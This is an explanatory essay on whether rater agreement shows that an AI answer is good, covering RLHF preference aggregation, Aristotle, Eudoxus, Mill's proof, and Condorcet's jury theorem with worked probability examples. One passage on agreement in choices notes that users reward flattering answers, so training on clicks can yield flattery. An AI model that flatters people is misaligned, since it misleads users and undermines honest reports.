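# Consensus and unanimity as guides to what is good when human preferences are aggregated for AI

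## What does it mean to treat agreement as a sign of value?

Companies that build AI systems shape them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Engineers usually cannot directly measure whether an answer is good, so they rely on a proxy for value, something they can observe instead. Agreement among the people they ask is one such proxy. Philosophers, economists and political theorists were arguing about what agreement shows long before AI developers began to use it.

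Suppose a user asks an AI system how much of a common painkiller to take for a bad back. The developer pays 100 raters to compare two answers. Both give a dose, but answer A adds several paragraphs of caution, while answer B is only two lines long. Ninety-five raters choose A, so the developer concludes that A is better and trains the system to produce more answers like it.

The usual method for that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. Raters rank several answers from a language model. If more than one rater judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a function that scores any possible answer (usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the probability that people prefer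 one answer to another to the difference between the two scores). Further training makes the language model produce high-scoring answers more often. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the answers the finished system will give, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest.

Real projects look much like the painkiller case. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compare pairs of long AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the training label. Lv and colleagues had already filtered out pairs with weak reports, which makes unanimity harder to reach. A pair that split the experts two to one gets the same kind of label as a unanimous pair, with one report marked as preferred and the other as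 rejected.

Researchers often leave the step from "preferred" to "good" unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 highly cited papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 79% never defined or described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. These counts are rough, because the reviewers agreed with one another about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modest after allowing for chance agreement.

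### Preferences, profiles and unanimity

A preference is one person's ranking of options, but a rater records only a choice made on a particular day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time when they had originally called one answer only slightly better. Ten people are too few to put much weight on the difference between those rates, but the overall rate is low enough to cast doubt on treating a single choice as a settled preference.

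A preference profile lists every group member's ranking of the same options. With three people and three answers, it might look like this:

- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben: A, then C, then B
- Chloe: C, then A, then B

All three people put A above B, and a majority, meaning more than half, puts A above C. Consensus is agreement among all or nearly all members of a group. A claim of consensus means little unless it states what share of people agreed and what question they answered. For example, 95 of 100 raters may agree that A is the better reply about the painkiller, even though the same 100 are evenly split on whether an AI system should recommend doses at all.

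The unanimity principle is a rule for turning a profile into a group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this settles the order of A and B but leaves the position of C open. Economists call the rule the Pareto principle, and papers on reward models call it Pareto optimality. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models, where a response that every rater prefers to another must get the higher score. They describe unanimity as "the strongest possible consensus signal". The principle relates a group's ranking to its members' rankings and contains no claim about goodness, so someone can accept it and still think that the whole group has ranked A and B the wrong way round.

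### Three things "consensus" can mean

The developer's conclusion about the painkiller answers could rest on any of three claims, and people use the word "consensus" for all of them.

On one reading, agreement is evidence of value. An answer is better or worse regardless of what anyone thinks, and agreement among raters helps indicate which. Robinson (2023) gives a simple example in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*. Alice thinks the cinema is open, Bob thinks it is closed, and a machine that must decide whether to send them there can treat both opinions as evidence. If the machine already has the correct opening hours, Alice's mistaken opinion should carry no weight. Moral opinions might work the same way if there are moral facts. Robinson is wary of assuming that crowds are good at identifying those facts, because a vote on the correct theory of physics would produce a "folk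 physics", and a vote on moral theory might do no better.

Another claim, the constitutive one, is that agreement makes a thing good or right. Some subjectivists hold that what is good for people just is what they want, or what they would want if they saw matters clearly. Some contractualists hold that a principle is right because people would accept it under fair conditions. John Rawls's original position is the best-known example. Imagined parties choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion, so they cannot tailor the principles to favour themselves. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that the economist John Harsanyi also imagined a chooser ignorant of his own identity, but arrived at utilitarianism, which Rawls rejected. Harsanyi's chooser had an equal chance of being anyone and maximised expected utility. What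 the choosers would agree to therefore depends on how the theorist describes them, and Robinson observes that people who disagree about morality can then disagree about which hypothetical agreement counts.

The developer faces a more immediate difficulty, because a hundred raters working through a queue of comparisons don't meet the ideal conditions Rawls sets for his parties. If agreement under ideal conditions is what makes A good, then an actual survey is at most evidence of what that agreement would be, and the developer is back to claiming that agreement is evidence of value.

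The remaining claim is that agreement makes a decision legitimate, meaning fair or rightful, whatever its quality. In another of Robinson's examples, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. No fact makes one holiday better than the other, so their wishes matter as inputs to a fair settlement. Coyne applies a similar idea to raters. Raters with authority give a developer reasons to act because of who they are, whether or not their opinions are correct. He thinks they can have such authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has consented to their authority.

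Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain the appeal of relying on agreement. Reasonable people disagree deeply about how an AI system ought to behave, so no developer can prove that its rules are correct. Advocates of democratic methods hope to justify the rules politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish this from the argument that democratic methods produce better rules, which needs its own support. They have doubts about both arguments.

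The legitimacy of a procedure and the quality of its result can come apart in either direction. A population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, Neuman notes, and its popularity would not establish its justice. A lone engineer might hit on the best possible rule and have no right to impose it. The painkiller survey looks different under each claim:

| Claim about agreement | What 95 votes out of 100 support | What would undo the conclusion |
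|---|---|---|
| It is evidence of an independent good | A is probably the safer or more useful answer | A pharmacist finds that the dose in A is wrong |
| It makes A good | A is better for these raters, because they want it or would want it if they knew the facts | The raters change their minds, or would do so on learning the facts |
| It makes the decision legitimate | The developer may fairly adopt A | The raters do not represent the people affected, or had no standing to decide |

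Under majority rule, a vote of 55 to 45 can be as binding as one of 95 to 5, so near-unanimity adds little to the legitimacy a fair vote already provides. Coyne therefore argues that measuring agreement between raters is a sensible check when they all aim at one standard, such as a fact about dosage. He thinks it is unsuitable when the raters represent a public with varied views, because a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

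Some developers use raters in a way that fits none of the three claims. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgements. Coyne calls this "extension": the raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. High agreement in such a pool shows that the raters have learned what the designers want. In a project that same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Ninety-five votes out of 100 would be better evidence of an independent good from the Anthropic pool than from the OpenAI pool, because the Anthropic raters were not selected for thinking alike.

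### When agreement counts as evidence

The evidential claim has a precise test. Agreement on A supports "A is better" only if such agreement is more probable when A is better than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

P(agreement | A better) / P(agreement | A not better)

Here "agreement" means that nearly all the raters choose A. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of such agreement if A is better, divided by the probability of it if A is not better. A ratio above 1 makes it more probable that A is better, a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

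In a hypothetical set of 200 past comparisons, experts later found that A was better in 100. The raters had agreed on A in 60 of the cases where it was better and 15 of the cases where it was not, so they were four times as likely to agree on A when it was better (0.60 / 0.15 = 4). Of those 75 agreements, 60 were correct, so learning that the raters agree on A raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 80%.

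Now suppose that A is always the longer and more confident answer, and that raters like length and confidence for their own sake. They agree on A in 90 of the cases where it is better and in 75 of the cases where it is not. The ratio falls to 1.2, so although the raters agree on A more than twice as often as before, their agreement raises the probability that A is better only from 50% to about 55%.

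The starting probability also matters. If A had a one-in-five chance of being better before anyone voted, a ratio of 4 would raise that chance only to one in two.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think something like the low-ratio case is common. They argue that raters who lack expertise in a subject judge answers by fluency, confidence and length, and that people reward agreement with their own views more consistently than they reward correction. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments and does not estimate how often raters make these errors, but it does identify a mechanism that would raise the ratio's denominator.

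Published agreement figures usually concern a different comparison, between observed agreement and what random guessing would produce. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels all gave the same label on 39.18% of items, against 6.25% expected from guessing. That is good evidence against guessing, but annotators who are not guessing may still share a taste or a mistake that leads them to agree on A when A is no better. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same kind of figure. Three annotators gave identical labels to 70 of 100 items, and the section reporting this is headed "the Task is Objectively Decidable". This agreement shows that different people can reproduce the labels, but only a check from outside the three annotators could establish whether the labels are correct.

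Such a check is easy to find for a drug dose or for code that either runs or fails, but hard to find for tone or tact. When asking the raters is the only way to tell which answer was better, nobody can estimate the denominator of the ratio, and a developer who cites agreement as evidence is assuming a value for it.

### Agreement in choices, judgements and reasons

Ninety-five identical clicks show that people chose alike, but those people may still judge differently. Robinson describes two people, Emma and Fred, who both want to keep taking holidays. Emma believes they have a strong moral obligation to give the money to charity instead, and Fred believes they have no such obligation. They would agree in a survey of what they want but disagree in a survey of what they think is right. Kazeev and Phan describe the opposite gap, in which users say they value honesty in an AI system but reward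 the answers that flatter them. A developer who trains on clicks will capture their taste for flattery and miss their shared opinion about honesty.

People who make the same choice may also have different reasons for it. Lv and colleagues asked their experts for one overall choice based on usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question, so two experts could pick the same report for different merits. Some raters in the painkiller case may have believed A's dose was more accurate, and others may have liked its responsible tone. If the dose turns out to be wrong, only the raters who cared about accuracy have a reason to switch. People can even agree on a choice for incompatible reasons, so that no single set of beliefs and aims supports what they all chose.

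People who make different choices can also agree at a deeper level, which a tally of their choices would not show. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* that people who differ in their values, beliefs and preferences may still share a "meta-consensus", for example on which of the competing values deserve consideration.

A survey's wording strongly affects what it measures. Coyne contrasts "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", which asks for a judgement of fact, with "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", which invites the rater to help decide. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suspects that this left them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Two raters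 who interpreted the instruction differently could therefore give the same rating while answering different questions.

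## Does the fact that everyone chooses something show that it is good?

The idea that people's choices reveal what is good is at least 2,300 years old. In *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasive speaking, Aristotle gives the rule that what everyone chooses is a greater good than what only some people choose, and what a majority chooses is a greater good than what a minority chooses. A developer who trains an AI system on the answer that 95 of 100 raters picked is applying the second part of this rule.

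### Aristotle's rule for speakers

Aristotle supports the rule in a single sentence, but the reasoning takes several steps:

1. What everyone desires is good.
2. The more desire there is for a thing, the better it is.
3. There is more desire for a thing when more people choose it.
4. So what all choose is a greater good than what only some choose, and the majority's choice is a greater good than the minority's.

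The starting point, that what everyone desires is good, is true by definition. Early in the chapter Aristotle explains that he uses "good" for what is desirable for its own sake, for "that at which all things aim", and for what they would choose if they acquired understanding and practical wisdom. On that usage, something everyone desires cannot be bad. But the definition covers only what *all* desire. If 60 citizens want a new harbour and 40 want a stronger wall, neither project is wanted by all, so universal desire cannot rank them. Ranking them requires the further claim that what more people want is better. Aristotle presents that claim as a consequence of the definition, but it does not follow.

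"More desire" can also mean either that more people want something or that people want it more strongly. Aristotle uses both senses, since he says earlier in the chapter that the greater goods are those men desire "more earnestly" for themselves or their friends. Suppose the 60 who want the harbour hope for slightly cheaper fish, and the 40 who want the wall live where the next raiders will land. The harbour would win a head count, but the wall may well win if we weigh how strongly each person wants it.

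Elsewhere in the chapter, Aristotle writes that whatever "all or most people of understanding", the majority of men, or the ablest judge to be good must be good, either without qualification or in so far as they use their understanding to judge. With that proviso, agreement counts because it comes from understanding, so a crowd that chose in a panic would lend no support. The groups he lists can also disagree, and he gives no rule for deciding between them if the majority prefers the harbour and the ablest engineers prefer the wall. He adds that what a better man would choose is a greater good, and his example is suffering wrong rather than doing it, which is not the popular choice.

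He also gives weight to the verdict of competitors and enemies, reasoning that if even they think a thing better, virtually everyone does. Another reason to value their verdict is that rivals have a motive to deny each other's merits, so they are unlikely to praise a thing that has none. By the likelihood-ratio test, this makes their praise strong evidence that the thing is good, and a few concessions from rivals may be stronger evidence than ninety votes from friends.

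Soon after the rule about majorities, Aristotle gives speakers arguments for the reverse. A speaker can argue either that what everyone shares is better, because lacking it is a dishonour, or that what few or none share is better, because it is rarer. Gold can be called better than iron because it is harder to get, and water can be called the best of things because we use it so often. Rarity and universal choice are compatible up to a point, since everyone may want gold while few people have any. Still, a speaker who can praise one thing for being common and another for being rare can argue that something is good whether many people have it or few do.

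Aristotle knew that he was collecting arguments for both sides, since he closes the chapter by describing its contents as grounds for speaking for or against a proposal. He cites the prosecutor Leodamas, who argued against Callistratus that the man who prompts a deed is guiltier than the man who does it, and against Chabrias that the doer is guiltier. These arguments had to be usable before an audience, but Aristotle need not have believed all of them, so including the rule about majorities doesn't show that it was his settled doctrine. The claim about universal desire is more likely to be his own view, because he defends something close to it in a work on ethics.

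### Eudoxus and the pursuit of pleasure

He does so while discussing Eudoxus of Cnidus, a mathematician and astronomer who was younger than Plato and older than Aristotle. Eudoxus held that pleasure is the highest good. As Davies (2023) explains in *The Hedonism of Eudoxus of Cnidus*, Aristotle provides the materials for reconstructing his arguments. The central one, in Book X of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, goes roughly like this:

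1. All creatures, with or without reason, pursue pleasure.
2. Each creature finds what is good for it, just as it finds its own food.
3. So pleasure is good for every creature.
4. What is good for all, and what all pursue, is the highest good.
5. So pleasure is the highest good.

The argument depends on the assumption behind the remark about food, which is that creatures reliably pursue what is good for them. Without it, the fact that all creatures pursue pleasure would not show that pleasure is good. *Eudoxus' Hedonism* (Aufderheide 2021) spells out a strong version of this assumption, that each animal by nature successfully chooses what is good for itself in all situations. In this reconstruction, the pleasure in question is pleasure overall, so an animal that accepts some pain for the sake of more pleasure is not a counterexample.

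The comparison with food is apt because animals that regularly ate the wrong things would sicken and die, so what a healthy herd grazes on is good evidence of what nourishes it. That evidence depends on a connection between the herd's tastes and its health, and people can break such connections. Poisoned bait, for example, works because it smells of grain. Every rat in the barn may choose it, but the hundredth rat's choice adds no evidence beyond the first's, because all the rats judge the bait by smell in the same way.

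Even if every creature finds its own good, pleasure could be good for all of them without being the highest good, since all animals pursue food too. Eudoxus also argued that adding pleasure to any good thing, such as a just act, makes it more worth choosing. Aristotle similarly objects that this shows only that pleasure is one good among others. He cites Plato, who argued that pleasure cannot be the highest good because a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, and nothing could improve the highest good.

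Aristotle remarks that people believed Eudoxus more for his character than for his arguments. Eudoxus was unusually self-controlled, so nobody suspected him of praising pleasure because he was fond of it.

Some opponents of the argument objected that what all things aim at is not necessarily good. Aristotle says they are talking nonsense, because "what everyone believes really is true", and anyone who attacks such a belief will hardly offer anything more credible. He grants that the opponents might have a point if only creatures without sense desired pleasure, but intelligent creatures desire it too. He adds that perhaps even the lower creatures have in them some natural good, stronger than themselves, that aims at what is properly good for them.

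Scholars disagree about how to interpret this reply, partly because it is unclear what the opponents claimed. If they said "not necessarily good", they were only objecting to an inference. Another translation of the *Ethics* has them maintain "that what all desire is not good", a much bolder claim that is easier to dismiss. If Aristotle refuted only the bolder claim, he left the modest one unanswered.

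It is also unclear how much Aristotle meant to defend. He had just rejected an argument that pleasure is the highest good, so his reply commits him at most to its being *a* good. He goes further in Book VII, in a passage that Kirwan quotes in *Truth and Universal Assent*, but even there he calls the universal pursuit of pleasure only "an indication" that the best thing is, in a certain way, pleasure, which makes it evidence that could mislead.

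Scholars disagree more broadly about Aristotle's method. Warren (2009) observes in *Aristotle on Speusippus on Eudoxus on Pleasure* that Aristotle approaches such questions dialectically, gathering views and counter-arguments without always making his own position clear. Many commentators think the whole *Ethics* starts from common beliefs and works through the puzzles they raise, but Salmieri disputes this in *Aristotle's Non-'Dialectical' Methodology in the Nicomachean Ethics*. Frede grants that Aristotle often calls it foolish to contradict what all people think, but denies that every common view therefore counts as one of the *endoxa*, the reputable opinions he treats as serious starting points.

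The reply is sensible as a rule about the burden of proof. Someone who rejects a belief that everybody holds needs a reason more credible than the belief, and sometimes has one. But universal agreement does not guarantee that a belief is true, because a whole population can be wrong about, say, what causes a disease.

Aristotle also shifts the subject slightly by answering a point about what all creatures *desire* with a claim about what everyone *believes*. His answer works only if desiring a thing involves taking it to be good. Animals may not have beliefs of that kind, which would explain why he has to suggest separately that a natural good is at work in them.

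### Mill on desire as evidence

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill appeals to what people desire to defend utilitarianism, the theory that actions are right in proportion to how much they promote happiness. He concedes that nobody can prove, in the ordinary sense, that something is worth having for its own sake, but he thinks there can still be evidence for it. He argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce that anything is desirable" is that people desire it. Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".

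Mill also needs to show that only happiness is desirable as an end, so he argues that people desire nothing else for its own sake. Virtue and money seem to be exceptions, but he says that people first want them as a means to pleasure and then, through long association, come to want them for themselves. He argues that virtue or money has then become part of their happiness.

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought that Mill had made an elementary mistake with the word "desirable". "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worthy of desire, just as "detestable" means what people *ought* to detest. Desiring a thing therefore does not show that it is desirable in the way that seeing it shows that it is visible. Moore points out that people can have bad desires, and Mill himself writes of a "better and nobler object of desire", which suggests that desiring a thing does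 not automatically make it good. Moore concluded that Mill had equivocated, because Mill's argument needed "desirable" to mean "desired" in the premise and "good" in the conclusion. If "I ought to desire this" meant only "I do desire this", the argument would end in a tautology and give no guidance.

Moore's objection is fatal if Mill was defining goodness as what people desire. Mill's own word, however, was "evidence", and defenders have built on it. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the reasoning, drawing on earlier scholars:

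1. When people desire a thing, it appears good to them in some way (philosophers call this doctrine "the guise of the good").
2. The way things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, though other evidence can defeat it.
3. So people's desire for a thing is some evidence that it is good.

Sayre-McCord's 2001 defence, *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, compares desire to seeing colour. If an apple looks red, that is a reason to think it is red, although a red lamp could explain the look equally well. This reasoning doesn't require defining "red" as "looks red", so Moore's charge of equivocation no longer applies. Orsi admits that the comparison doesn't quite fit the text, because Mill wrote "visible", and seeing an apple doesn't consist in its *appearing visible*. He suggests that Mill meant more broadly that we infer what is really good from what we desire, just as we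 infer what is really there from what we see.

On this defence, desire is evidence that can be defeated, so it falls short of proof. The defence also doesn't justify Mill's claim that desire is the *sole* evidence. Orsi suggests that even if nobody had any aversion to destroying trees for fun, there might still be some other evidence that it was undesirable.

On this account, some choices are not evidence. Mill described people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves down. Orsi argues that this impulse is not a genuine desire, because the person still sees the fall as something to avoid. Habits raise a similar problem. Mill wrote that "that which is the result of habit affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If a rater clicks on the longer answer out of habit, the click is still counted, but by Mill's standard it is not evidence that the answer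 is good.

Some scholars reject the evidential reading. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, takes Mill's argument to be deductively valid, with "desirable" meaning the same as "desired" at the point where a chain of justification ends. If he is right, desire at that point does not indicate a further fact about goodness, so it cannot indicate one wrongly. Orsi's reading treats desire as evidence of value, while Millgram's treats it as part of what makes a thing valuable.

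On either reading, it matters what people agree about. Suppose everyone at a table wants the last slice of cake. They share a desire in that each would say "I want it", but they are in conflict because each wants a different person to eat it. The universal desire for one's own happiness is like this, and so is the pursuit of pleasure that impressed Eudoxus. The fact that everyone desires their own happiness may show that happiness is good for whoever has it, without showing that anyone has a reason to promote the happiness of all. A critic quoted by Seth (1908) objected that Mill's "aggregate of all persons" is nobody, and that a good must be a good for somebody.

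### Who counts as a competent judge?

Mill also appeals to agreement earlier in the book, when he answers the complaint that a philosophy of pleasure is fit only for swine. He replies that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which by asking people who know both. If "all or almost all who have experience of both" decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. If the experienced judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final.

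Mill's use of consensus here is much more careful than a count of everyone's desires. He specifies who must agree (people who know both pleasures) and on what question (which is better worth having, leaving aside morality and consequences). The opinions of people who have tried only one of the two pleasures don't count, however many of them there are. He writes that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

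Deciding who is competent to judge pleasures is difficult. Mill knew that many people begin with a youthful enthusiasm for noble things and sink into indolence and selfishness. He says that some choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, knowing that it is less valuable. Others take up lower pleasures because their capacity for higher ones has died from lack of sustenance. No doubt both things happen, but if preferring the lower pleasure is enough to prove weakness or lost capacity, no vote against the higher pleasures can count. The remaining judges will be nearly unanimous because of how Mill picked them, much as InstructGPT's raters tended to agree with the researchers who had selected them for agreeing. To avoid this, Mill needs a test of competence that does not depend on how people vote. For music, he might ask whether a listener can follow the separate voices in a fugue before asking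 whether she prefers it to a drinking song.

A person may also have experienced both pleasures but be less able to enjoy one of them. Mill wants judges who are "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" the two. A scholar who finds cards dull has played them, but she may never have enjoyed them as a keen player does. Socrates may likewise not know the fool's side of the question, even if the fool doesn't know his.

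Even a competent judge can choose one thing while judging another to be better. She might stay at home and watch television, for example, though she knows that going to a concert is worth more to her. Orsi argues that, on Mill's view, the lower pleasure must look more desirable to her at the moment of choice, even though her considered judgement is against it. If enough judges did the same, most could choose television even though most judged the concert to be better. Mill's test would still favour the concert, because it depends on their judgements.

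Mill defends the panel's authority by saying that there is "no other tribunal", even for deciding which of two pains is sharper. That is a good reason to consult the panel, but its verdict can be wrong even if there is nowhere else to appeal. Perhaps the panel can't be wrong here, because a pleasure's value consists in how it strikes the people who know it. In that case, if the panel splits 51 to 49, different things may be good for different members, and the 49 have no reason to accept the majority's verdict about their own enjoyment. Later philosophers have looked instead to what each person would prefer if better informed, though that proposal has its own difficulties.

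### From more choosers to a better choice

Each of these arguments assumes that the choosers are good at choosing. Aristotle asks for understanding, Eudoxus trusts nature to guide each creature, and Mill insists on experience. Without some such condition, the majority may pick the worse option. Suppose 100 experienced foragers choose between an edible mushroom and a poisonous one, and 90 pick the edible one. Then 100 visitors who go by appearance face the same choice, and 90 pick the poisonous one, which is prettier. Both tallies are 90 to 10, so someone who saw only the tallies couldn't tell which group had chosen well. Asking another 900 such visitors would make the majority larger but no more reliable. Condorcet's theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, states conditions under which larger numbers do help.

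Reliability matters less when there is no right answer, as when Robinson's Carla and Dan choose between skiing and snorkelling. But then a count of people's choices is evidence only of what they want.

Even if people always chose the better option, the number who chose it would not measure *how much* better it is. If 100 people are offered either £10 or £20, all of them will presumably take the £20. If the choice is between £10 and £1,000, all of them will take the £1,000, so the count stays at 100 although the advantage has grown from £10 to £990. A better option can even attract fewer people. More people may well take a £10 note than a pension worth £5,000 that comes with forty pages of small print. In the vote on the harbour, every citizen may be right about his own interests, yet a count gives more weight to cheaper fish for 60 people than to the safety of 40.

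A count does reflect degree in one common situation, where people's errors are partly random and become rarer as the difference between the options grows. If 100 people lift two jars and name the heavier, perhaps 60 get it right when the difference is slight, 95 when it is moderate, and all 100 when it is large. Once everyone agrees, the count can't rise any further, however much larger the difference becomes.

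The Bradley-Terry model applies the same reasoning to preferences, and it comes close to turning Aristotle's "the more a thing is desired, the better it is" into a formula. If a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the gap between their scores is

score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With 60% support the gap is about 0.4, and with 95% support it is about 2.9. For the jars, a larger gap would indicate a larger difference in weight. But for the two painkiller answers, the gap is about 2.9 whether 95% of raters prefer A because B's dose is dangerous or because A has a friendlier opening line.

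## When is a majority more likely to be right than one person?

In a 1785 essay on majority decisions, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet gave conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. This result is now known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote, as a jury might choose between convicting and acquitting. It has four premises:

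- There are two options, and one of them is correct (or better) however the group votes.
- The voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right.
- All voters have the same competence, *p*, which is the probability that a voter picks the correct option.
- *p* is above 1/2, so each voter does better than a coin toss.

It follows that a larger group is more likely to reach the correct decision than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, which cannot tie), and that the probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. In *Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first conclusion, which they call "growing reliability", and reject the second, which they call "infallibility".

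### The arithmetic of majorities

Suppose three voters each have a competence of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Adding these up, the majority is right with probability 0.648. For any odd number of voters *n*, the formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

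Here *k* is the number of correct votes, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. List and Goodin (2001) calculated the results for 11 and 101 voters at competences of 0.6 and 0.51 in *Epistemic Democracy*. The column for 0.4 follows from the column for 0.6, because a voter who is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time.

| Voters | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.4 |
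|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.021 |

Adding two voters to a single voter, all of competence 0.6, shows why extra voters help. The new voters change the result only if they both disagree with the first. They correct her mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overrule her correct vote with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the improvement from 0.600 to 0.648. In a larger group, two new voters matter only when the existing majority leads by a single vote, but they are still more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one.

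The conclusion about very large groups depends on the law of large numbers, which is also why a fair coin lands heads close to half the time over many tosses. If every voter has a 0.51 probability of being right, the share of correct votes in a huge electorate will almost certainly be very close to 51%, which is enough for the majority to be right. The probability of a correct majority rises slowly at first, and is only 0.737 with 1,001 such voters. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives a probability of about 0.99999999987 with 100,000 voters.

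By the same reasoning, a large group of poor judges is almost certain to be wrong. If competence is 0.4, the best jury has one member. Goodin and David Estlund point out that in a large electorate that meets the other premises, a vote of 60% to 40% indicates that average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40. We can't tell which from the tally alone, as with the foragers and the visitors choosing mushrooms.

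### Why separate votes are still correlated

A secret ballot can stop voters from copying one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language, share many ideas about how guilty people behave, and may all be sitting in the same stuffy room.

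Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists aren't allowed to talk to each other, but if the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will still make the same wrong forecast. A shared theoretical assumption, or weather that gives them all a headache, could also lead them to the same error. Learning that one economist was wrong makes it more likely that the figures were misleading, and so more likely that the others were wrong too.

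A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the evidence in a trial is sound with probability 0.8, and each juror then has a competence of 0.7. Otherwise the evidence is misleading, and competence falls to 0.3. One juror is right with probability

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

so the jurors satisfy Condorcet's premise about competence. They are not independent, however. If one juror is right, the probability that another is right is about 66%, and if the first is wrong it drops to about 55%. The next table compares these jurors with fully independent ones who are also right 62% of the time.

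| Jurors | Independent | Relying on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

The two groups are nearly equal at first, but a huge jury that relies on shared evidence can't do better than 80%, because its majority is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Adding jurors cancels out personal lapses, such as missing a remark, but not errors that come from the shared evidence. Similarly, the raters in the painkiller example all read the same two answers, and the paragraphs of caution in A may reassure all of them about a dose that few can check.

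When voters copy one another, even a little copying can cancel the advantage of a large group. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider groups in which each member follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Very large groups remain infallible only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the chance that a voter judging alone is right. If *p* is 0.6, the limit is one in six. If everyone instead follows the leader one time in five, then whenever the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority of a very large group is wrong too. The leader is wrong 40% of the time, so a million voters are no more reliable than the leader alone.

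The theorem fits best when each voter can produce new evidence. If 50 chemists each run their own test for a substance in a liquid, a fifty-first chemist adds another test. A thirteenth juror hears the same testimony as the other twelve and only adds another opinion about it. Even the chemists' tests could all be wrong for the same reason, such as the acidity of the liquid.

### The tension between independence and competence

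One possible repair is to compare only cases with the same common causes, such as trials in which jurors hear the same kind of misleading testimony under the same conditions. Because we already know about the testimony, learning that one juror is mistaken doesn't help us predict whether another is. The remaining differences between jurors are personal, like tiredness or a wandering mind, so the independence premise becomes believable.

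The competence premise then becomes hard to believe. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer recorded on CCTV. Jurors may be right in most criminal trials, but they will usually be wrong in trials like that one, and some may be right only because they weren't paying attention to the recording.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Across trials in general, jurors are plausibly right more often than not, but their votes are correlated. Across only the trials that share a particular set of common causes, their votes are independent, but each juror may be right less than half the time. Both conditions could hold in an artificial example, but Dietrich and Spiekermann claim that in realistic decisions we almost never have good reason to believe both for the same grouping of cases.

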